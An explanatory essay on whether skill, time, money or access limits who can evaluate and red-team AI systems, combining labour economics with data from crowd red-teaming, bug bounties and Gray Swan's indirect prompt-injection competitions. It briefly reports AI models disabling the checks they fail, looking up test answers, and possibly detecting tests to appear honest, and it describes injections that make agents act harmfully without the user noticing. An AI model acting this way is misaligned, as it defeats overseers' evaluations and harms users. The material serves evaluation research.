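# Skill, time and money as limits on who can evaluate and red-team AI systems

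## What evaluators and red-teamers do, and who does it

AI developers test their systems before and after release, and governments, nonprofits, academics and members of the public test them too. Most of this work is either capability evaluation or red-teaming. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, including dangerous things. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before someone with worse motives does. The people who do this work range from salaried virologists to students who give up an afternoon. They face different obstacles, so it is hard to say whether more free time or income would lead to more useful testing.

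### Measuring a system and trying to break it

In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had access for about a week to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. SecureBio (2026) ran its evaluations on them and compared the results with those of other models and human experts. On the fixed-question tests, the model outscored every expert. A capability evaluation like this one produces scores, and SecureBio can use the same questions to test the next model.

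Red-teaming is closer to exploration. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Probably no one would have written a test for that in advance. Once the testers had found it, OpenAI could build safeguards and an automated check for it.

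In practice people blur evaluation and red-teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red team" from military war games, where it meant the side playing the enemy, through cybersecurity to AI. It notes that AI testers often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example by giving it tools or better instructions. The difference affects what a result proves. A red team that breaks a system has shown that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows rather little, because the weakness may be somewhere nobody looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that faults escape detection most often when the red team has limited access or resources. A low score on a capability evaluation is similarly ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability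 or the tester may have failed to draw it out.

Evaluators also run uplift trials, experiments that compare people working with and without AI help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these trials, automated tests and expert red-teaming as the main ways of studying misuse. Red-teaming does not replace uplift trials because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, red-team reports rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

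### What the work demands

The easiest job is to talk to a chatbot and try to make it do something it should not. One of CSET's worked examples is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to users who know neither the law nor the limits of AI. Almost any literate adult can look for such failures with a browser, an account, some imagination and instructions that define a failure. Getting started doesn't take long either. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned academic workshop with 45 minutes of red-teaming, in which groups would get a short demonstration, attack a commercial chatbot and write a one-page report.

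Testers also have to document what they find. Ahmad and colleagues have them record the exchange, the category of harm, how serious it is and often why they think so, because a developer can do little with a complaint it can't classify. The researchers also expected, in 2024, that more robust models would take more effort to break. So although 45 minutes is enough to take part, finding something the developer doesn't already know may take far longer.

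Some testing requires specialist knowledge. Scientists helped OpenAI test how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, and other outside testers have contributed knowledge of medicine, law or the politics of a region. A tester who can't tell a working protocol from a plausible but wrong one can't judge whether the answer is dangerous. Gaining this expertise may take a decade, but the testing can be brief. When OpenAI recruited outside experts in 2023, it told them that five to ten hours in a year might be enough. The equipment is modest, but testers may need a version of the model that the public can't use, without some or all of its safeguards.

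Some kinds of specialist are much scarcer than others. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa and can tell when a chatbot's Hausa is insulting, though a developer's office may contain none of them. Few people anywhere can assess advanced virology. In technical fields, evaluators need more knowledge as models become more capable, as Ahmad and colleagues warned. SecureBio's April result gives some idea of how far this has gone. An expert whom the model outscores on a fixed test may struggle to judge its answers in an open conversation, where there is no answer key.

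Building tests for AI agents requires a different skill, software engineering. An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. To test one, someone has to build a task, a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where the agent can do no damage) and a scorer. The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), requires builders to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample of the test, to write automated checks for any custom tool or scorer, and to check the logs by hand for faults that would make a model look weaker than it is.

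It is also experimental science, and an evaluator can get the code right and the science wrong. The best guide to this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is mainly about simpler question-and-answer tests, but many of its practices carry over to agents. The procedure for elicitation goes roughly like this:

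- Explore by hand on a few items, perhaps two to five.
- Tune the prompts and settings on a separate set, typically 70–80% of the items.
- Report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which nobody has looked at during tuning.

An evaluator who tunes on the same items used for the reported results will tend to overstate what the model can do. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. The evaluator also has to work out how many items and repeated trials are needed to support the conclusion, put error bars on the result, and read transcripts for cheating. Models sometimes look up the answers online or disable the checks they are failing.

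Existing software only partly removes the need to code. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and found a trade-off between convenience and flexibility. The convenient tools are built around a fixed idea of the attack, while flexible ones such as Inspect, the UK institute's framework, require testers to supply data and write code. A team of child-protection workers without a programmer, for example, is limited to the threats the toolmaker had in mind.

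Figures for how many days evaluators get are easier to find than figures for how many hours of labour an agent test takes. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold to suit the model or re-run failed tests. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four.

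A full-time evaluator working eight hours a day has 160 hours in 20 business days and 32 hours in four. A volunteer with ten free hours a week has about 40 hours and 8 hours. In four days, the volunteer could at best run an existing test.

The hardest job is judging a developer's whole risk case, meaning its argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use or release. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two stages that developers usually carry out internally, assessing what the model can do and assessing the safeguards. Outsiders can check either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI combined automated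 benchmarks with expert assessments to decide whether Astra had reached this level. An outside reviewer would have to decide whether that evidence supports OpenAI's verdict.

A reviewer therefore needs to know how evidence that looks good can mislead. A developer may report only results with safeguards switched on, which hides what the model could do without them. A low rate of deception may mean that the model is honest or that it detected the test, a concern that the evaluator Apollo raised about Sonnet 4.5. To check for these problems, the reviewer needs full internal reports, red-team transcripts, details of the training data and measurements of how well the filters work. Outsiders often see much less. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Reading the evidence behind that assurance would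 presumably take someone weeks. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, are very recent. According to NPR, Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026.

### Who does it

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) sort red-teamers by how they are paid, what expertise the work requires and how closely they are tied to the organiser. Hired professionals, such as security analysts or doctors, are employed or contracted for their expertise. Outsourced contractors work for a firm that sells labour to the developer, earn by the hour or the task, and usually follow set guidelines. Paid crowdworkers take single tasks through platforms such as Prolific and often start with little expertise, though they can acquire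 it. Unpaid volunteers take part out of interest, to learn, or because the system affects people like them.

Pay is a poor guide to skill in this scheme. Volunteers' expertise varies widely, and a nurse who joins a public exercise may notice more problems in a chatbot's medical advice than a contractor working through a checklist. People with free time may also reasonably choose to spend it on something else, because some of the work consists of getting a model to produce racist, sexual or violent material and then reading it. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological harm among the risks to testers.

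Invited experts fall between professionals and volunteers. OpenAI (2023) set up its Red Teaming Network with an open call, which closed that December, for people in fields including chemistry, law, linguistics and child safety. It wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field but did not require experience with AI. OpenAI would pay members for the projects they joined, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and said that even five hours a year would be valuable. It would also choose the members for each project, so those with more free time could not do more testing for the network unless OpenAI selected them.

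Governments employ their own evaluators. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the institute has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. The institute belongs to the Network behind the guidance on elicitation, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. Specialist nonprofits also employ evaluators. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in a year and now combines skills in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, which suggests that one person seldom has them all.

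The field is still small. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, claims that the people able to do expert evaluation at scale work mostly for AI developers. The claim isn't based on a headcount, but if it is even roughly right, many of the people qualified to check these companies from outside already have full-time jobs inside them.

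### Skill, time, money and access

Skill here means the knowledge and practice that a testing task requires. Time means the hours a person can give to the task, and whether those hours fall in the right week. Money means both personal income and an organisation's budget. A person with enough income can afford to drop a shift and test instead, while an organisation's budget pays for staff, software and the computing that large agent tests use.

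People can slowly convert skill, time and money into one another. Income can buy free time, and enough free time, with some teaching, can produce skill. Access is a separate limit. It means permission and the technical means to test a system, including unreleased models and internal records. Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and some ability to retrain the model. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. Money can buy much of this access for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and take apart after release. For an unreleased or closed model, the developer decides who gets access, however much skill, time or money a tester has.

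Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), however, summarizes the European code as requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and to give those evaluators adequate access. A signatory is exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the signatory can't secure such evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the second exemption, a shortage of qualified people may lead to a model being released without any outside testing.

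Giving testers access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, protect secrets and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues count this demand on internal capacity among the main obstacles to opening up further. The company's engineers, rather than the testers, may therefore be the ones short of time.

If people had more free time, they would almost certainly test public chatbots more, though it is unclear how much of that testing would find anything new. A retired virologist with every afternoon free cannot help test an unreleased model unless she is invited. Even with an invitation and four days to work, she may need a programmer. Finding out which input limits testing in a given case requires a comparison that changes one input and holds the others constant.

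## How to tell whether skill, time or money is the limit

Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would raise output but more of the others would not. In a laboratory with ten microscopes and two technicians, the binding constraint is technicians, and an eleventh microscope would add nothing. For AI testing, the question is whether the field would find more problems if its testers had more free hours, if its organisations had more money, or if more people knew how to do the work. Employers' own accounts are a poor guide, because employers who offer too little pay and employers who face a real lack of qualified people both complain that they can't hire. Labour economists have argued since the 1950s about how to tell these cases apart, at first for engineers and scientists.

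### What a labour shortage is

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going wage and conditions. If a nonprofit can't hire a virologist at half the usual salary, that suggests its offer is too low, but it is only weak evidence that virologists are scarce. Normally, higher wages attract more workers and deter some employers until supply matches demand.

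Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, tried to define "shortage". According to Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, they found three meanings in use. The first is that there are fewer workers than society ought to have, such as too few teachers for small classes. The second is that employers want more workers than they can get at the going wage. The third, which Blank and Stigler preferred, is that the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past. Salaries then rise, and employers give some of the work to lower-paid people with less training.

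The sign of a shortage is rising pay relative to other occupations. Blank and Stigler looked for this among American engineers. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, they found that since 1939 engineers' salaries had fallen relative to manufacturing wages and the incomes of doctors, dentists and lawyers, which is evidence against a shortage of engineers.

Claims that the world has too few AI evaluators are often about how many society ought to have. Someone may believe, perhaps correctly, that the world needs 5,000 of them. But if nobody has funded the posts, the limit is employers' money to hire evaluators, not a shortage of labour in Blank and Stigler's sense.

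Some posts can stay empty for years even if higher pay would fill them. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) attributed this to demand that keeps growing. In Veneri's summary, a "dynamic shortage" occurs when demand rises rapidly and persistently, supply responds weakly to pay, and firms and workers react slowly. Firms need time to notice that they can't hire at their current salaries and to settle on higher ones, and workers need time to hear about the new salaries and move.

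Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, models many linked markets, but a single market is enough to show the mechanism. Let X be the number of vacancies and p the level of pay. Employers raise pay in proportion to their vacancies, so dp/dt = kX, where k measures how fast they react. Each unit of extra pay closes m vacancies, while growing demand opens e new ones a year, so dX/dt = e − mkX. If the market starts in balance, vacancies rise and level off at e/(mk). Pay keeps rising, at a rate that approaches e/m a year, but never reaches the level that would fill every post.

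As an invented example, suppose that demand grows by ten posts a year, that each extra $1,000 of pay closes one vacancy, and that employers raise pay by $500 a year for every vacancy. Vacancies settle at 20, and pay rises by $10,000 a year while staying $20,000 below the market-clearing level. If employers react twice as fast, vacancies settle at ten and the gap in pay halves, but pay still rises by $10,000 a year. Open posts are therefore decent evidence of a shortage when pay is rising steeply, and much weaker evidence when pay is flat.

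In the version with many markets, Arrow finds that pay usually ends up rising in all related occupations, even where demand hasn't grown, because workers and employers can switch between them. If AI companies bid up pay for machine-learning engineers, evaluators' pay will probably rise too, even if demand for evaluation hasn't grown. Comparing pay in the two occupations doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Barnow and colleagues point out, relative pay may look flat during a shortage if the comparison occupation also has a tight market.

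Official statistics don't help much either. Veneri looked for American occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment and pay had grown much faster than average and unemployment was well below average. Only seven of 68 met all three criteria, and she found reports of a shortage in just one of those, special education teaching. Computing jobs did not meet them, even though employers were complaining loudly about shortages. This is partly because official categories are coarse. Barnow and colleagues note that American statistics group all computer programmers into one occupation, while employers want people who know a particular language. An AI evaluator is probably counted as a software developer or a data scientist.

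Barnow and colleagues judge whether a shortage is real by what employers do. An employer with a real shortage is likely to advertise more widely, ask for overtime, lower the minimum qualifications, train people, replace labour with machines or turn down work. The American National Academies describe similar adjustments in laboratories, where technicians take over some of the engineers' tasks when engineers are scarce. An AI evaluation organisation that does none of these things and just leaves an advertisement up may not need the person very badly.

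### What each limit would look like

If time is the limit, some people could do useful testing today but don't because they have jobs, children or exams. If they got a free month, with no extra training, the number of new findings should rise roughly in step with the hours they work. Students might also report more findings during university holidays. The cleanest experiment would recruit willing testers, pay for a random half of them to take leave, and count what each person in both halves found.

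Money is the limit when capable people are available but nobody can afford to hire them. In that case, new funds should soon lead to more staff who can do the work, without a steep rise in pay or a drop in standards. Blank and Stigler (1957) give a rough example of budgets governing staffing in *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists*, a chapter of the same book. Across 35 American colleges and universities, the number of physics teachers per 1,000 students correlated at 0.93 with income per student and 0.91 with research spending per student. For mathematics teachers, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.67.

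Such figures still can't show that more money for every college would have produced more physicists, because a rich college may have hired its physicists away from a poor one. Similarly, when an evaluator wins a large grant and fills its posts within months, the field gains staff only if the new hires came from jobs outside testing, not from another evaluator.

If skill is the limit, extra hours from untrained people add little, and extra money mostly raises the pay of the few qualified people. Jobs stay unfilled even at good salaries. Employers start to train people or relax their requirements, and a small number of testers produce most of the results.

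In practice, a money limit can look like a skill limit. Veneri gives the example of American schools that must pay all teachers on the same scale, so they can't match what private firms offer mathematics graduates. The posts stay open, but a higher salary would fill many of them. Nonprofit or government evaluators with capped salaries may be in the same position, so vacancies such as METR's are hard to interpret without knowing what the employer offered and whether it raised the offer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Why is real wage growth anemic?* adds that complaints of a shortage are especially weak evidence when they come from firms with monopsony power, which can hold pay down because workers have few other employers to choose from. It looks instead for few available workers combined with unusually strong wage growth.

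If a tenth of the crowdworkers in an exercise find most of the flaws, they may be more skilled or may have worked most of the hours. An organiser needs to compare findings per hour to tell which, but few exercises record hours worked.

All of these predictions assume that testers already have access to the system.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical robust AI system, a novice finds a flaw once in 10,000 hours of trying and an expert once in 100. In a hypothetical weak one, a novice needs 20 hours to find a flaw and an expert needs five. An organiser can recruit either 1,000 novices for ten hours each or five experts for 160 hours each, a full working month.

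| Testers | Total hours | Expected findings, robust system | Expected findings, weak system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 10,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 5 experts | 800 | 8 | 160 |

The novices have 12.5 times as many hours, so they find more whenever an expert is less than 12.5 times as fast as a novice. An expert is four times as fast on the weak system and a hundred times as fast on the robust one. The "1" in the table is an average. If findings arrive independently and at a steady rate, the 1,000 novices have a 37% chance of finding nothing on the robust system, compared with well under 0.1% for the experts.

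Doubling the novices' free time brings 500 more findings on the weak system but only one more on the robust system. Hiring a sixth expert for the month brings 1.6 more findings on the robust system, which would take novices 16,000 hours. So if the developer fixes the easy flaws, the same 1,000 people could be limited by time one year and by skill the next.

These totals include duplicates, which would be common on a weak system. If the system had 50 distinct flaws, all equally easy to find, the crowd's 500 findings would cover practically all of them, and the experts' 160 would cover about 48. The crowd's lead would shrink from 340 findings to about two distinct flaws, and the developer would have to read about 450 duplicate reports from the crowd.

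The crowd benefits from its variety of viewpoints. If ten of the 50 flaws are insults in Hausa and none of the five experts reads Hausa, the experts can't find more than 40, however long they work. Using a single rate for "novices" and another for "experts" doesn't account for this.

Learning the tools takes up a larger share of a group's total time when each person has only a few hours to give. If everyone needs five hours to learn them, the novices lose 5,000 of their 10,000 hours and the experts lose 25 of their 800.

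### What bug bounties show about large numbers of searchers

The closest we have to real data on large crowds of testers comes from bug bounties in software security, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for companies. The number of rewarded bugs rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs.

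This is better than the duplicate problem would suggest. Maillart and colleagues' preferred explanation is that each person brings a different mix of skills and habits, finds the flaws that mix suits, and then stops finding new ones. They conclude that a programme should focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

The 1.10 may overstate how much extra searchers add. A large, famous website with many bugs probably attracts more searchers, which would produce the same pattern even if extra searchers added little. The data also come from rewards, so they may leave out people who searched and found nothing. On the robust system above, that would be nearly all of the novices. The figure describes successful bug hunters and is weak evidence of what a random volunteer would add.

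Results were also uneven among those who succeeded. In the upper part of the distribution, only about one in 40 people who found at least a given number of bugs, say three, found at least ten times that number. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no record of hours worked, so they can't separate talent from persistence.

Discoveries also slowed as a programme aged, roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the rate in week 32 is a quarter of the rate in week one. An individual has good reason to leave before then, because within one programme the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the accumulated reward grows. Many go to newer programmes. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new launch in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. Time therefore looks limited across the whole market,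 since an organiser who attracts a crowd to a new exercise may be drawing it from someone else's.

### What payment does to volunteers

Organisers who offer volunteers a little money may not get more effort from them. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that among people offered money, larger amounts brought better performance, but people offered money could do worse than those offered none.

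In an earlier version of the paper, *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), 160 Israeli students took a quiz of 50 questions. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up. A quarter of the students got nothing more, and the other groups were also paid 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. Students with no payment per answer averaged 28.4 correct answers, compared with 23.1 at 0.1 shekels, 34.7 at 1 shekel and 34.1 at 3 shekels. Much of the drop at 0.1 shekels came from students who barely tried. In that group, 11 of the 40 students scored under 16, compared with 6 of the 40 who weren't paid per answer.

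In a second experiment, which was closer to volunteering, ninety pairs of teenagers collected for charity door to door. Pairs who heard only a speech about the importance of the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1% of their takings collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219, which was statistically indistinguishable from the unpaid result. The evidence that small payments do harm is only suggestive, because in each experiment a gap as large as the one between no pay and the lowest pay would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

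Still, most people seem to guess wrong about it. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn money from a quiz-taker's correct answers, and 46 chose to pay the 0.1 shekels out of their earnings.

This result is a reason to be wary of paying red-teamers a token reward for each finding, but it doesn't justify leaving them unpaid. The quiz-takers had already turned up and had to stay for 45 minutes to collect their money, so the experiment measured effort among people who had already committed their time. A nurse who would have to give up a shift to take part may come only if she is paid a day's wages.

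### Skill as stored time and money

The discussion so far has treated skill as fixed, which is reasonable for a test that starts within days but not over several years. Gary Becker, the economist who did most to develop the theory of human capital in the 1960s, treated training as an investment in which people give up time and money now to work more productively later. A skill may therefore be missing this year because there was too little money for training some years earlier.

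Veneri also points out that when an occupation needs years of education, supply lags behind demand even if employers raise wages at once. Higher pay for virologists may persuade an undergraduate to become one, but the training will still take years. A programmer who already knows machine learning might learn to build agent tests much faster, so skill may be a limit for ten years in one part of the field and for a few months in another.

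Becker also argued that employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that workers can take to a rival, so workers mostly pay for it themselves, often by accepting low pay while they learn. Much of an evaluator's knowledge is portable in this way, and AI companies can usually outbid a nonprofit for it. People without savings may be unable to afford the low-paid years, so low income may explain part of an apparent lack of talent. Veneri mentions one remedy that employers use, which is to help pay for someone's studies if they agree to stay for a set time afterwards.

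Training also takes time from people who already have the skill. The five experts in the earlier example find eight flaws a month in the robust system. If each spends one day a week teaching, they find 6.4 a month, or about 19 fewer over a year. If they have trained two new experts by then, the team of seven finds 11.2 a month and makes up the loss in another six months. The teaching is therefore worthwhile over three years but not over one, so whether this team should spend its next grant on testing or training depends on how soon it needs results.

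The value of training also depends on whether there will be jobs. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, caution that training more scientists without also creating posts for them at least ten years ahead is destabilising. A funder who pays for two years of training and then leaves may produce capable evaluators who take other work.

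## Open exercises, competitions and bounties

When organisers let almost anyone test an AI system, a small minority usually does most of the testing. A count of their successes can't show whether they are more skilled or just worked more hours. One of the oldest large exercises is still among the most useful on this question, because its organisers estimated how well each person did per attempt.

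### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to get its language models to say harmful things. The company recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The researchers didn't know what expertise the workers had. Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics. At each turn the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. After each conversation, workers rated how successful they had been from 0 to 4.

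Mechanical Turk workers got $7.50 to $9.50 per set. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage. The Upwork freelancers got $20 an hour. Anyone who finished a set could do more.

The workers made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people made about 80% of them. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 conversations each, and everyone else averaged roughly 28. At ten conversations an hour, the 50 worked about 62 hours each and the others about three.

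To compare ability, the researchers needed a score for each attack. They trained another AI model on the workers' choices between answers, used it to rate how harmless each reply was, and kept the lowest rating in each conversation. Then they fitted what statisticians call a mixed-effects model. In outline, it is:

lowest rating = average + worker + AI model attacked + harmlessness of the worker's stated aim + recruitment platform + chance

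The "worker" term is one number per person that estimates how far that person's typical result differs from the average, after allowing for the other terms in the sum. Low ratings mean harmful replies, so a worker with 60 very effective attacks gets a clearly negative number, while one with 600 mediocre attacks gets a number near zero. Anthropic assigned workers to AI models at random, so nobody could seem more effective by choosing models that were easy to attack.

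Estimates are still less reliable for workers with few attempts, so a model of this kind pulls those estimates towards the average. In the simplest version, it multiplies a worker's raw deviation from the average by n/(n + r), where n is the number of attempts and r is the variance due to chance divided by the variance between workers. If r were 20, a worker with five attempts would keep 20% of the raw deviation and one with 600 would keep 97%, so a brilliant worker who left after one set would be rated close to average.

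Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective. This is better evidence of skill than the uneven number of conversations per worker, but it doesn't separate talent from practice, since someone on their 600th conversation has had plenty of time to learn. It also doesn't account for how long a person thought about each attack. The rating measures how harmful a reply was, not whether the developer learned anything from it. Some workers reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which is a sensible way to earn more when paid per set.

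More hours from the same crowd might not have filled the gaps. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a type of successful attack that appears in none of the crowd's 38,961 attacks. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that targeted the models' ability to write it. Some workers asked about bombs or drug synthesis, but the researchers weren't sure those workers could judge the answers.

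Even for less technical harms, people disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, and agreement among them and the original workers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Short events and the wider record

In 2023, attendees at DEF CON, a hacker conference, red-teamed models from several developers in a public exercise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines it alongside five company exercises, including one in which Anthropic used crowdworkers. The crowds had limited time and could only send inputs and read outputs. They mostly tried to produce the easier kinds of harm, which may have left the harder kinds untested. Expert teams had looser limits on time and computing, sometimes got versions of the models without safeguards, and explored their chosen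 risks in more detail.

The review attributes the crowds' narrow focus to lack of time. That is plausible, but the experts also had more knowledge and better access, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. An organiser could test the effect of time by giving half of a conference crowd an hour and the other half a week. People also need time and money to get to a live event.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human red-teamers. It sorts the exercises under several headings, though most appear under only some of the headings.

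| Feature | Exercises sorted | How they divide |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 15 | 9 used specialists in a subject, 4 expert red-teamers, 2 crowdworkers, 1 the general public (one exercise counts twice) |
| Number of people | 19 | 15 had under 100, 3 had 100–999, 1 had 1,000 or more |
| Length | 9 | 2 took under an hour, 4 hours to days, 3 weeks |
| Incentive | 14 | 12 offered money, 2 something else |

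Large open exercises are therefore unusual, and length is the feature recorded least often. Recorded lengths range from thirty minutes to two weeks, but these are the periods organisers set, not the time participants spent working. The thirty-minute figure comes from Anthropic's crowdwork, where the busiest people must have spent dozens of hours. In a two-week exercise, one participant may work every day and another only twice. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts.

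Some of the review's classifications are doubtful. It lists HackAPrompt, a 2023 prize competition in attacking language models, among the exercises with fewer than 100 people, although the organisers presented it as global in scale. The review also reports that entrants worked in teams for money and that most of the instructions suggested no strategies. The lack of suggestions probably gave an advantage to people who had attacked such systems before.

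Differences in instructions can also make exercises hard to compare. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, where AI systems did the attacking, changing only the instructions changed the success rates. If people respond similarly, two equally able crowds could get different results because one organiser wrote a better briefing.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs open online competitions with support from AI developers and governments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

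*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a narrower competition held in late 2025. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, entrants usually had to make the agent do something harmful without its user noticing.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
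|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 days | three weeks |
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per entrant | about 900 | 585 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per entrant | about $86 | $86 |

The last three rows are ratios of figures in the other rows. The prize pool and the number of entrants both fell by a factor of about 4.3 between the two competitions. This is consistent with larger prizes attracting more entrants, but two competitions with different tasks and lengths can't establish that.

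Both competitions were open to people with little experience, partly because paid specialists had done the hardest preparation. Staff wrote 44 scenarios for the first competition and 41 for the second, built the simulated tools, and set up automatic judging. Government experts ruled on appeals in the first competition. Entrants in the second could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would have to find out much of this. Having many entrants with free time is much less useful to an organiser who can't afford this preparation.

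Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few entrants made a large share of the contributions, which they take as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. As with Anthropic's crowdworkers, the pattern could also arise if a few people worked long hours.

The similarities among the successful attacks provide somewhat better evidence. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Finding the original idea may have taken insight, but reusing it with small changes probably took mostly patience. A developer deciding what to fix might count those 63 successes as closer to one. The fifth group came from nine people, so some ideas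 don't depend on one gifted entrant.

This reuse may also explain why successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. In software bounties, by contrast, Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries slow down as a programme ages. A software bounty normally pays for a flaw once, but Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates used against the same model in the same scenario, so entrants could keep adding successes without finding new weaknesses.

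### Whether harder systems shut people out

The share of entrants who succeed at least once is an imperfect measure of how much skill a system demands, because it also depends on how long people try. If every attempt had the 3.2% average chance of success, ten attempts would give someone a 28% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5% per attempt, ten attempts would give a 5% chance and 100 attempts a 39% chance. The share would fall as systems became harder to break even if every entrant were equally skilled, and it would rise if they all had more free time.

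The late 2025 competition gives a rough upper limit on this share for one hard target, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Entrants attacked it about 12,000 times and succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, or about 60 times. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers. If Opus did too, fewer than half of its attackers broke it, and the share was even lower if anyone succeeded more than once.

About 19,600 attempts were made against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.5% succeeded. That is nearly 1,700 successes, enough for every attacker to have had ten. Entrants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios used in the main results, and Opus in 13 of them. The share of people who succeeded was therefore probably lower for Opus, the more resistant model, although these totals would also be consistent with a few people achieving nearly all the successes against both.

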